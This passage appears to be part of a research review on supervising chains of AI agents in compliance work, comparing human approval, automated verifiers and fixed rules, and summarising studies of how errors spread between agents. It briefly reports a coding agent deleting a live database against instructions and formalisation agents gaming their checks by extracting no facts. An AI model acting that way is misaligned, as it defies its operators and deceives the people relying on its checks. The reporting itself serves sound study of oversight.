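One view is that other automated systems should check the agents. An article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, argues that agents produce records faster than any team can read them, so only other fast systems can realistically watch them. It adds that these systems should alert people instead of acting themselves. The AEPD writes that where a company automates its processing, supervision "must be automated in the same way, or even more". The ICO doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively and expects that they may need supervisor agents.

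At the bank, a verifier (a model or program that checks another agent's output before it is used) could read each file after the classification agent and assign its own label. The case continues if the two labels agree and goes to a person if they differ. If they differ in 3% of the 10,000 events, the privacy officer reviews 300 cases a year, slightly more than one per working day, and can spend an hour on each.

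This also suits the short deadlines. A verifier can finish within minutes at any hour, so if the severity agent rates an incident as major, almost all of DORA's four hours remain for a person to resolve any disagreement. If a person instead checks every case in order of arrival, an urgent case may wait behind dozens of harmless ones.

Supporters of automation also question how reliable human compliance work is. *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a shorter article based on their paper, notes that companies commonly give regulators inaccurate or outdated data. The paper itself suggests that future agents may do compliance work more reliably than people, as well as faster and more cheaply. An automated verifier also doesn't get tired, and a company can require it to apply the same checklist to every case.

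The Mondaq article makes the strongest case against routine approval. If a system is right 99.7% of the time, doubting any one output can seem irrational, and colleagues may see a reviewer who asks questions as an obstacle. A privacy officer who approves 40 such outputs a day would encounter a wrong one about every eight days, after more than 300 correct ones. The article calls people who approve without time, context or expertise "the loop's decorative trim". Its remedies still involve people, and include random samples that bypass the normal review queue, audits that look for correct answers reached for the wrong reasons, and clear instructions for stopping an agent when something looks slightly wrong.

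In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Paul Ohm gives the broadest argument for automation. He reasons that most compliance work is legal work, and that it tends to be simpler and more routine than the rest of what lawyers do, so anything AI can automate in legal practice should be even easier to automate in compliance. He cites experiments in which law students worked faster with AI tools and did better on most tasks. He also finds that the duties in the EU's AI Act consist largely of analysing information and writing documents. On this basis, he predicts that compliance costs will fall close to zero.

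Ohm is writing about cost, however, and does not argue that companies should stop reviewing what their agents produce. He expects cybersecurity to need human expertise for now. Rules that require people to confer, such as board scrutiny, cannot, by definition, be fully automated, and he expects ambiguous rules to be hard to automate too. To readers who think language models make too many mistakes, he replies that time will tell, and that if models cannot handle even routine compliance work, the case for regulating AI becomes stronger. That may be a good argument for regulation, but it would not help a company that had already relied on such a model.

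O'Keefe and Frazier also provide for human review. They propose that some AI regulations should take effect only once software can automate compliance with them. In their sample clause, which concerns export controls on AI models, the software's false positive and false negative rates must each be at most 1%, and it must produce an easily understood summary "for additional human review". The percentages are only illustrative, but review would matter even at those rates. With the bank's 10,000 events and 50 reportable breaches, a chain at both limits would file about 50 true reports and 100 false ones.

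### Fixed rules decide and language models only read

The third view is that language models are good at reading messy documents but should not be trusted with the legal decision. Foley & Lardner's *From Static Compliance to Living Compliance* sets out this approach for health care administration. The law firm wrote it with the founders of XY.AI, a company that builds such systems, so its authors have an interest in the design. They describe the division of work this way: "The language model interprets the request; the execution engine performs the action." The execution engine is ordinary software that follows written rules and always gives the same output for the same input.

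For the bank's email, the division could look like this:

| Step | Performed by | Result with correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the facts | Language model | Health data on 640 employees; twelve known recipients |
| Calculate severity | Fixed formula | 3.25, high |
| Determine the duty | Fixed rule | Notify the authority and the employees |
| Draft the notice | Template filled with the extracted facts | Notice ready for approval |

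The main argument is repeatability. The AEPD explains that a small difference, such as one changed word fragment or a delayed reply from another service, can change what an agent does. The same case may then lead to different actions on different days, which weakens any test or audit carried out in advance. The AEPD considers this preventable, but preventing it requires control over the sources, software versions and memory that agents use. The company should record those conditions and the settings that govern the model's randomness so that it can rerun a decision. Fixed rules make this easier because the bank can save the extracted facts and apply the rule to them again, without needing the model to reproduce its answer.

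Repeatability also helps with audits. Foley & Lardner and its co-authors want each record to include the inputs, the rules applied and any human authorisation, so that an auditor can replay the decision instead of relying on someone's memory. A company could then answer many audit questions with a database query. For example, the bank could list every case it closed in the past year with a severity between 1.75 and 2. If it later decided the cut-off was too high, it could apply a lower one to those cases and see which decisions changed.

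Errors would also be easier to locate. A lawyer can read the rule that turns a severity score into a duty and approve it once, before the system handles any cases. When a decision is wrong, the bank can check whether the extracted facts or the rule caused the error. If a language model did both jobs in one step, its written explanation might not show which part went wrong.

This design suits DORA's numerical thresholds better than the GDPR's and the SEC's tests, which require judgement. For those tests, the company has to write its own rule or send the question to a person. Foley & Lardner and its co-authors advise starting where the rules are clear and mistakes cost only money. They also want people to approve higher-stakes actions, such as submitting a complex insurance claim.

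### The sick-leave case under each view

In the sick-leave case, where the classification agent misses the health data on the second worksheet, human approval helps only if it also covers decisions not to notify. A privacy officer who approves only notices never sees the case, because the chain doesn't draft one. Even if she also approves closed cases, the register entry will look sound to her, so the approval screen should show her the file itself, with both worksheets, as well as the agents' summary. The false report about the "sickness cover" list is easier to stop, because the draft notice reaches her before it leaves the bank and she can compare it with the file.

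With machine checks, the verifier reads the spreadsheet, finds the reasons for sick leave in "Q3 notes" and labels the file "health data". Because the two labels differ, the case goes to the privacy officer. But if the verifier receives only the extract that the classification agent used, it will probably make the same mistake. Supporters of this view would therefore give it the original file, and perhaps use a different model with different instructions.

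A fixed rule applied to the wrong label calculates a severity of 1.0 and requires no notice every time it runs. A better design would also have rules for the input. Ordinary software could count the worksheets, and a rule could block the severity calculation until the model had extracted data from each one. This would catch the unread worksheet, but not a model that read "Q3 notes" and mistook it for a staffing plan.

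### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how chains of agents fail, and researchers can test many of the claims, such as the claim that errors grow from agent to agent. A single check before filing might be enough if later agents often correct earlier ones, but if they build on each other's mistakes, the bank needs a check right after classification, before the wrong label is used in the severity calculation and the legal reasoning.

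Fixed rules protect well against errors when a model reads the file correctly but misapplies the law. If the model misreads the file, applying the rules still leads to a wrong decision.

A verifier will catch few of the remaining errors if it fails on the same files as the classification agent, and human approval adds little if reviewers stop opening attachments after a few hundred correct cases.

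The less often people review individual cases, the more a company depends on testing the chain before deployment. The tests have to reveal rare failures, such as an agent missing something important on a spreadsheet's second worksheet, and the chain has to behave in operation as it did in testing.

Finally, the views differ on how far a company can undo an error. The AEPD advises companies to consider whether they need a way to reverse what their agents do. If the bank can correct a false notice the next morning, reviewing notices after they go out may be enough. If it wrongly closes a breach and discovers the mistake six months later, the error is harder to put right, because the 72-hour deadline has passed and the employees may have suffered harm that a notice could have helped them avoid.

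## Whether errors grow or fade between agents

If a company knew how often later agents correct an earlier mistake and how often they build on it, it would know where in the chain to put its checks. Several research groups tried to measure this in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments, a single false statement reached every agent. In another, later agents corrected or weakened more than half of the claims the researchers tracked. Much of the difference comes from where the error started, what the later agents could see, and what the researchers counted as an error.

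### Errors as a contagion

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim as an infection that passes between agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or would no longer hold without it. Quoting the claim in order to reject it does not count. The probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t is s_i(t), and one round later it is

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − ∏(1 − β · s_j(t))]

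The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The spread rate β is the probability that one agent's output passes the claim to a reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim through a check, a correction or forgetting. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the agents that i reads passes it the claim. If β is 0.4 and the severity agent reads two agents that have both adopted the claim, that chance is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The result is the same even if both agents got the claim from the same place.

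While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation simplifies, and the claim spreads if

βρ(A) > δ

Here A is a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent reads another, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) equals k. The condition then means new adoptions outpace recoveries.

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per layout. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted the agents whose output contained it. The table shows the fitted rates and the ρ(A) of each layout.

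| Layout | β | δ | ρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (four agents around a hub) | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with occasional links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on the links | 82% |
| Mesh (everyone reads everyone) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The mesh reaches almost every agent with the lowest β because each agent has four chances per round to pick up the codeword.

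### Chains and loops

The codeword reached 92% of the agents in the one-way chain, even though the chain fails the growth condition (0.92 × 0 is less than 0.005). The condition concerns loops, where a claim can multiply from round to round by returning to agents that have already passed it on. Nothing returns in a one-way chain, so ρ(A) is zero whatever the value of β, but a claim can still travel from one end to the other.

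For a compliance chain that handles each case once, the product of the pass-on rates is therefore more informative than ρ(A). With a rate of 0.92 at each handoff, an error by the first agent would reach the second in 92% of cases, the third in 85%, the fourth in 78% and the fifth in 72%. In the sick-leave case, there are three handoffs from the classification agent to the filing agent, so the wrong label would reach the filing agent about 78% of the time.

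Loops can also form without being planned. The bank's file catalogue creates one because the classification agent looks up labels it wrote itself. If an agent reads only its own earlier output, ρ(A) is 1 and the condition becomes β > δ. Every fitted pair in the table meets this condition by a wide margin.

However, the codeword was a meaningless string, so no agent had a reason to correct it. A δ close to zero shows that text survives being handed on, but it is weak evidence of whether agents notice mistakes. The fitting procedure also started all five agents at the average observed after the first round, rather than with one infected agent. β therefore summarizes the whole curve and is not a count of successful handoffs, and the 78% is only an illustration.

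Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to runs with persuasively worded false instructions. δ again stayed at or below 0.02, but β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985, and the fit was looser. Two systems with the same star layout had β values of 0.22 and 0.47, so layout alone evidently does not determine how readily an error spreads.

### Six frameworks and one outdated notice

Xie and colleagues ran a more realistic test using six frameworks, which are software toolkits for connecting agents. Each system had three or four agents in roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. The researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved in the first agent's standing instructions.

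In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had. The notice spread step by step through the chains, reached all the workers in a star once the hub had it, and reached every agent in the meshes within three steps. Some of these systems included a reviewer or a quality checker, but these did not stop the spread.

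In the two star systems, an error that began at the hub reached all agents. An error that began with a worker had to pass through the hub to spread further, and it reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

The same paper also contains much lower figures from a separate experiment, in which the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, without persuasive wording, and checked whether it affected the finished product. With LangChain this happened in at most 3.3% of runs on any of three types of task, while with MetaGPT it ranged from 5% to 46.7%. The two experiments measured different things, but part of the gap probably arises because language models learn to follow standing instructions, whereas they can weigh a remark in a message against the rest of the task.

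A label in a compliance chain is closer to the instruction. The severity agent is prompted to look up the data type in a particular field and put it into a formula, with nothing to suggest that "simple contact data" is one opinion among several.

### Predicting the result from single agents

Xie and colleagues give every agent in a system the same β. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent separately and calculate from this what the whole system will do. Their method, called REPA, works as follows:

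1. Run the same task twice, once clean and once with a planted error, keeping the models, prompts and layout the same.
2. At every agent, let another language model score how far the input and the output differ between the two runs. The scores go from 0 to 1 and cover four kinds of error: wrong facts, unsupported statements, departures from the source and irrelevance.
3. Fit two sets of coefficients for each agent. One describes how the planted error and the changes in earlier outputs combine into a change in this agent's input. The other describes how a change in its input becomes a change in its output.
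4. Start from the measured size of the planted error and apply the coefficients in the order in which the agents run, using each predicted output as input for the next agent.

For one kind of error in a simple chain, the last step is to multiply the planted change by each agent's ratio of output change to input change. Suppose three agents have ratios of 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2. A planted change of 0.8 then leads to a final change of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.2 ≈ 0.43. The first two agents shrink the error, and the third enlarges it.

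For larger systems, the same calculation is

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + W^L)MBz

where z is the planted error, B feeds it to the agents exposed to it, M turns changes in input into changes in output, W carries a change one handoff further, L is the number of handoffs on the longest path, and C selects the final output. If agents work in a loop, REPA treats each turn as a separate step, so the sum always ends. It can therefore estimate the effect of an error in a one-way chain, where the growth condition is of no help.

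Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models in six layouts, using questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Across different conditions, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured strength of the effect averaged 0.84, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. A regression that predicted the final output directly from the planted error, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. In tests on ten subject areas, REPA's correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

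REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the direct regression. It could help a company judge which of two designs is more fragile, but not estimate how many of its breach reports will be wrong. The scores are another weak point. When Yu and colleagues compared the scoring model with two stronger models, agreement was good for wrong facts (0.87) and moderate for unsupported statements (0.60), but they note that this comparison does not validate the scores used in the prediction test.

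The method can also locate a faulty agent. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, REPA identified that agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest change. In a related experiment, restoring the original prompt of the agent REPA selected raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.31, almost matching the intact system's 0.32.

Perhaps the most useful result for compliance is that a planted error did much less damage when only one agent received it. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. In the second case, the other agents still had the correct text, which usually kept the answer correct.

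A wrong value in a shared case record resembles the first situation. The sick-leave label formally passes from one agent to the next, but it also resembles the first situation because none of the later agents has the spreadsheet.

### When later agents correct errors

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studies errors that the models made by themselves. Chains of two or three agents answered questions on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The researchers split the answers into single claims and gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on reference facts and a language model's judgement.

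In 250 runs with three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. In another 250 runs with two agents, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers also matched each claim with its counterpart in the next agent's answer:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Error weakened | 19.4% |
| Error preserved | 21.3% |
| Error amplified | 7.3% |
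| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| Correct claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Meaning changed | 1.6% |

Correction was thus far more common than amplification. But factual accuracy fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute part of this to deletion and overcorrection, since an agent can lower the hallucination score by removing a doubtful sentence as well as by checking it. A missing sentence may do little harm in an encyclopedia article, but in a breach assessment it could be the remark that some account numbers look genuine.

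The choice of models may also explain part of the fall in the score. The first agents' average across all 500 runs, 0.418, matches GPT-5.3's average in the study to six decimal places, and the final score in the three-agent chains matches Llama 3's average just as closely. These runs seem to have always put GPT-5.3 first and Llama 3 last, so Llama's more cautious answers could explain much of the improvement. However, a comparison of six orders suggests that the chain also contributed. When GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, well below its 0.418 in first place. The paper announces longer chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but gives no results for them.

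An agent can also spoil a correct input. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for all these possibilities in a method called IE-Prop, which estimates the risk that each agent's answer is wrong. An earlier method assumed that a doubtful sender can only increase the receiver's risk. IE-Prop reads both agents' messages and estimates two effects on the receiver, one for the case that the sender was right and one for the case that it was wrong. It weights them by the sender's estimated risk r:

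adjustment = (1 − r) × effect if right + r × effect if wrong

It then adds the adjustment to the log-odds that the receiver makes an error, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converts the total back into a probability.

A doubtful label can raise or lower the next agent's risk of error, depending on how that agent uses it. Suppose the classification agent's label has a 30% risk of being wrong, and the severity agent's own risk is 12%, or −2 in log-odds. If the severity agent copies the label, the effect on its log-odds might be −0.5 when the label is right and +3 when it is wrong. The adjustment is 0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 3 = 0.55, and the risk rises to 19%. If the severity agent's answer shows that it reopened the file and questioned the label, the effect of a wrong label might instead be −1. The adjustment is then −0.65, and the risk falls to about 7%.

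Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on systems of four small Qwen3 agents that answered maths, medical and general knowledge questions. They scored it by how often it gave a wrong final answer a higher risk than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the maths and medical questions, reading the exchange between the agents scored higher than reading only the receiver's text in 46 of 54 comparisons. In one-way chains, following the risk over several handoffs instead of one raised the average score from 0.631 to 0.655.

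The improvement is consistent, but 0.655 is too low to rely on when deciding which breach notices a person can skip. The method also needs many past cases with known correct answers, and it can score a handoff only after the receiver has replied. A company could still use it before filing if the chain waits for the score.

### What the layout changes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared three layouts in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* by putting mistakes into agents' answers on four kinds of task, including coding and maths. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy, where one agent directs others that can also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two layouts, a one-way line and a flat group.

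*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) also supports using a central coordinator. In the paper's first version, agents that worked without seeing each other's output multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. However, on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent layout did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The steps in breach assessment also depend on earlier ones, so splitting the work among five agents may itself reduce accuracy.

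A central agent has an advantage because it can compare what the others report and discard what does not fit, as long as it is not the source of the error. The star systems studied by Xie and colleagues fit this explanation. The hub held back most errors that began with a worker, but an error at the hub reached every agent.

The bank would have a better chance of stopping the classification agent's mistake if its orchestrator could send a label back with a question, instead of following a fixed table and passing on whatever label it receives. The bank would also have to protect this orchestrator more carefully than any other part of the system, because a wrong rule in its instructions, such as "files from HR contain only contact data", would affect every case.

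### What carries over to breach reports

None of these experiments involved a breach report. Most of the tasks were question answering, maths or coding, and in three of the six studies the researchers planted the errors. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents work well in software engineering because programs can check the results and mistakes surface quickly. They name law among the fields where agents struggle most, because a qualified practitioner has to assess the output.

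The favourable results are the hardest to transfer to compliance chains. A model that reads a false statement about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training. Jamshidi and colleagues found lower hallucination scores for photosynthesis (0.265) than for the Roman Empire (0.473) or black holes (0.487), which they link to how firmly a subject rests on checkable facts. The severity agent can't learn from training what is on the second worksheet of an HR spreadsheet. It can correct the label only if it can open the file or if something else in the handoff contradicts the label.

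The agents in that study also saw the original question and all previous answers, whereas the bank's filing agent receives a page of labels. The bank's chain therefore probably makes fewer corrections than the 35% in the table, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

The high infection rates do not apply directly to compliance chains either. Xie and colleagues counted an agent as infected if it repeated or relied on the planted claim, even if the final result would have been the same without it. In a breach assessment, a wrong value can pass through all five agents without changing which notices go out.

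Experiments with planted errors may overstate how often later agents recover. Researchers can plant an error in an easy case that later agents would otherwise get right, but an agent's own mistakes cluster in confusing cases, which are also hard for the next agent.

The importance of access to the evidence does seem to carry over. Errors did the least damage when other agents still had correct information, and the most when all of them depended on the same faulty source. This is a reason for the bank to check the label immediately after classification and to give at least one later agent the original file. The bank could measure the effect in its own chain with paired runs like those of Yu and colleagues, using fault injection, the deliberate planting of errors in a test system.

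### Documented incidents

There is no known public case in which a chain of AI agents missed a reportable breach or filed a false breach report because of an error passed between them. The closest evidence is a catalogue of failures by AI agents in general. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record was required to have a source and a supporting quotation.

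In 92 of the records something went wrong without an attacker, and in 87 of these the failure harmed a real party. The failures include destructive commands and text published without instruction. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. An error by a single agent can start a cascade but is not itself a cascade. The registry has a category for systems of several agents, but in none of the cases that Kumar and colleagues describe in their paper did one agent's wrong output mislead the next.

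Events without consequences rarely become public, so the share of harmful failures, 87 out of 92, does not show that 95% of agent failures cause harm. Nobody knows how many agents were running without incident, either. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates or judge how well controls work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether a control held. The researchers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they labelled it.

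The records serve mainly to identify gaps in existing tests. InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 test cases, contains only attacks, so it cannot reveal failures like the 92 that happened without an attacker. A misread spreadsheet is a failure of this kind.

The absence of a public case is weak evidence that such chains are safe. Few companies are likely to run the full chain without checkpoints yet. The registry can also include only events that somebody has noticed and written about, and this is unlikely to happen with a missed breach.

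## Whether fixed rules contain errors

In a fixed-rule design, a language model usually still extracts the facts of the case, and models are beginning to write the rules too. Several research groups tested models on both tasks in 2026, but none tested a full breach assessment.

### An audit chain with fixed inheritance rules

In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) built a chain of five agents for IT-Grundschutz, a security standard from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Companies can use the standard to show that they manage security risks as NIS2 requires. An auditor lists a company's assets, such as applications, servers and rooms, and records which of them depend on which. The auditor then rates how much protection each asset needs, selects the parts of the standard that apply to it, and checks the individual requirements.

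In the automated version, language models extract the assets and dependencies from the company's documents. A model also rates each business process as normal, high or very high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Fixed algorithms then pass these ratings along the dependencies:

- Under the maximum principle, a component inherits the highest rating of anything that depends on it.
- The cumulative effect can raise the rating of a component on which many others depend, because they would all fail together.
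- The distribution effect can lower a rating, for example for a server that stores encrypted data without the keys.
- If these principles give different ratings, the highest one applies.

The last rule, as Muth and Margraf describe it, would cancel every reduction under the distribution effect, because a lowered rating can never be the highest. If the software works this way, it makes the same mistake for every component that deserves a lower rating.

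### One missing dependency

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples applies the maximum principle to its instant payments. The payment process needs very high availability and depends on a payment application, which runs on a server. In the model, only the process has a rating of its own, and the other two components start at "normal".

| Component | Both dependencies recorded | Link from application to server missing |
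|---|---|---|
| Instant payments (process) | Very high | Very high |
| Payment application | Very high | Very high |
| Server | Very high | Normal |

The algorithm works correctly in both columns. In the second, it finds nothing that depends on the server, so the server's protection needs stay at "normal". IT-Grundschutz requires a separate risk analysis for components with high or very high protection needs, and the server would not get one.

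The error could also affect a breach assessment, because DORA's criteria for a major incident include whether it affects critical services. If an intruder disables the server and the severity agent consults this map, the agent finds no critical service that depends on the server and wrongly classifies the incident as minor.

A missing link does not always change the rating. If the server also runs a second critical application, and the model recorded that link, the server still inherits the "very high" rating. Real systems often have such overlaps, so there are fewer wrong ratings than missing links.

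### What the agents got wrong

Muth and Margraf tested the chain on RecPlast, a manufacturer that the BSI invented as a worked example. The BSI's experts had already completed the whole audit, with 134 assets, 881 dependencies and 3,497 requirements, so the researchers could compare each step with a reference answer. The table shows the model with the best F1 score at each of three steps.

| Step | Best model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
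|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the assets | gpt-oss-120b | 49.7% | 55.2% | 52.3% |
| Find the dependencies | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6% | 70.1% | 53.8% |
| Assign parts of the standard | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 74.5% | 50.9% |

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high.

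For the assets, low recall is a more serious problem than low precision. Every model missed more than 40% of the assets, and the inheritance rules can't protect a server that isn't on the list. The researchers could trace all the additional assets the models listed to the company's documents, and an auditor they interviewed welcomed such additions because people tend to overlook devices such as internet-connected vacuum cleaners.

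Muth and Margraf write that they accepted only exact matches for dependencies, but their scores add up only if a link between the right components with the wrong type of relationship counts as half a match. By that calculation, Claude Haiku 4.5 got about 380 of the 881 dependencies exactly right (43%) and about 470 partly right. The type can matter because "required" and "required for" point in opposite directions, so confusing them can put a rating on the wrong component.

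When a model extracts a dependency, the chain's software confirms it if the target component exists in the company database. This stops dependencies on invented servers, but an invented dependency between two real components can pass. Muth and Margraf found that models often added dependencies that were merely plausible, for example by assuming that a web server always connects to a certain type of database.

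The protection ratings were mostly too high. For availability, 60 of the assets should have been "normal", and no model rated more than 4.1% of them correctly. GPT-4o mini rated only four assets too low across the three categories, but only because it rated nearly everything "very high". GPT-4.1 distinguished better between the levels and rated 23 too low. The maximum principle can make overestimates worse because it passes one exaggerated rating to everything the process relies on.

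In the last step, a language model judged whether the company met each requirement. The best model, GPT-4.1, was right 32% of the time. The reference answer is "yes" for 2,854 of the 3,497 requirements, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 82%. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, while the reference has 97 "no" answers. Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could find relevant passages but couldn't tell whether a passage proved that the company had implemented a measure or only mentioned it. Some of the missing proof may not be in RecPlast's documents. The low score also doesn't show how many of the 97 real failures the models found, which matters most for safety.

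These results partly support the argument for fixed rules. Models judged compliance poorly, which is a reason not to give them that task, but they were also unreliable at extracting facts, which the fixed-rule design still requires them to do.

Muth and Margraf tested each step separately so that errors from one would not affect the scores of the next. They argue that errors compound along the chain, and the three-component example shows that they can, but the study did not measure how often they do. Most of the models were small and cheap, chosen for smaller companies, and none was among the strongest of 2026. But RecPlast's documents use standardised terms throughout, and the researchers expect worse results on a real company's untidy records.

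### Newer models

Stronger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 240 tasks from six fields, with the facts of each case spread over several files. A tax case, for example, might include a spreadsheet of the days someone spent in each country. Each task required about nine connected rules on average. In one setting, the model had to find the relevant rules in the original documents. In another, it had to reach the answer from verified rules, and in the third it had to both find the rules and reach the answer.

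GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest average score in all three settings:

| Setting | Average of six fields | Tax | Cybersecurity | Procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rules | 62.5% | 65.4% | 64.8% | 57.8% |
| Apply verified rules | 60.4% | 86.4% | 56.8% | 43.1% |
| Do both | 55.3% | 85.9% | 47.8% | 26.9% |

Providing the correct rules raised the average score by only about five percentage points. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from gathering the facts or from applying the rules to them. The test can't separate these two causes, because the models did both. Fixed software would remove only the errors in applying the rules. The number of rules doesn't explain the difficulty either, since the models scored far better on the tax tasks than on the procurement tasks, which involved fewer rules. The researchers built the tasks with GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that they did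 not test.

Specialised products do not reliably avoid this problem. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, asked five purpose-built assistants 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. Only two consistently outperformed general-purpose systems with web or document search. Training a small model on one type of document can work better, but the result may not transfer to other types. In *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026), a model trained on legal text reached an F1 of 0.86 on a GDPR dataset, but models trained on that dataset did poorly on HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

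The direction of the errors also varies. The models in the IT-Grundschutz test reported far too many failures. In *CompliBench* (2026), which tested whether models detect breaches of company guidelines in customer service dialogues, GPT-5 and most other models were better at recognizing compliant replies than violations. A company therefore can't adjust its rules on the assumption that its extraction agent errs on the safe side.

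### Turning the GDPR into rules

The fixed-rule design also needs somebody to write the rules. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) used language models to write them. One agent invented a case for a GDPR article, wrote the article as a set of conditions and exceptions, and extracted the facts from the case. Ordinary software applied the rule to the facts. Four other agents scored the case, the form of the rule, the logic and the law from 0 to 100, and the first agent revised its work until the average score exceeded 70.

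Rules with clear triggers worked best. Article 20 gives people the right to take their personal data to another service. The agents correctly applied this right when a person requests their own data, the processing is automated, and the legal basis is consent or a contract, with an exception for harm to the rights of others. In the test case, a fitness app offered its customer only screenshots or PDFs. Under the agents' rule, she still had the right, because a company's refusal doesn't remove it. Some cases under Article 32, on the security of processing, also went well.

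The agents did badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions, duties that a company breaches by doing nothing, and rules that depend on who holds the data. In one case, an outside medical provider lawfully examined a manufacturer's machine operators, and the company's HR department then asked for details such as anxiety scores and medication. The agents applied the medical exception to the whole programme and concluded that HR could store and use the data, but the exception covers only the health professionals. The rule was valid code and the software applied it correctly, yet the conclusion was wrong. In the bank's chain, such a rule could excuse any email of health data to HR.

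Another rule made the right to data portability depend on a completed identity check. A company may check a person's identity before it sends the data, but the right exists with or without that check. In a third case, the question was whether a planned change to a consent form would be lawful, but the agents extracted facts about the old form. The researchers also saw the agents game the test. An agent could reach an expected answer of "false" by extracting no facts, which left the rule with nothing to act on.

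Human reviewers found these problems after the automated checks had passed the samples. An average score can hide a serious flaw. If three of the checking agents give 95 and the one that checks the law gives 0, the average is 71. Six annotators selected 120 samples that seemed clear from the 400 that passed and sorted them into good and bad, and a legal expert reviewed the result. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many were bad, and even that number would not give an error rate for all 400, because the annotators selected only samples that seemed clear. No two annotators assessed the same sample, so the study also doesn't show how often reviewers would agree.

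*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such rules work. GPT-5 translated three laws into code and a checklist of factual questions. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions for each case, and the code determined which articles the organisation had violated. The table compares this method with asking the small model directly.

| Law | Recall, asked directly | Recall, with code | F1, asked directly | F1, with code |
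|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 96.0% | 84.5% | 46.0 | 90.7 |
| GDPR | 72.8% | 74.7% | 43.5 | 61.2 |
| Korean privacy law | 87.5% | 80.0% | 29.4 | 55.3 |

The code improved F1 mainly by reducing false accusations. For the Korean law, precision rose from about 18% to about 42%. But under two of the three laws, the system with code missed more violations than the small model did alone. A company most worried about missed violations might not consider this an improvement.

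The advantage also shrinks when the alternative is a strong model. On questions about American telemarketing rules, Qwen2.5-7B was right 44.6% of the time alone and 92.0% with the code, while GPT-5 was right 90.7% of the time without the code. That 1.3-point difference between GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B with the code is about as large as GPT-5's variation between runs.

In one Korean case, explicit rules helped identify a deadline that GPT-5 missed. An organisation's duty to notify people of a data breach without delay began when the police reported the breach. It notified them four months later, soon after receiving the results of an investigation, so the notice looked prompt. The checklist connected the deadline to the police report because it had separate questions about who had to act, what they had to do, when and where.

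Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks establish only that the code is a well-formed decision procedure, not that it preserves the meaning of the law. Repeating the checks did not solve this. Scores stopped improving after about ten rounds, and after 14 rounds the GDPR score was 12.7 points lower.

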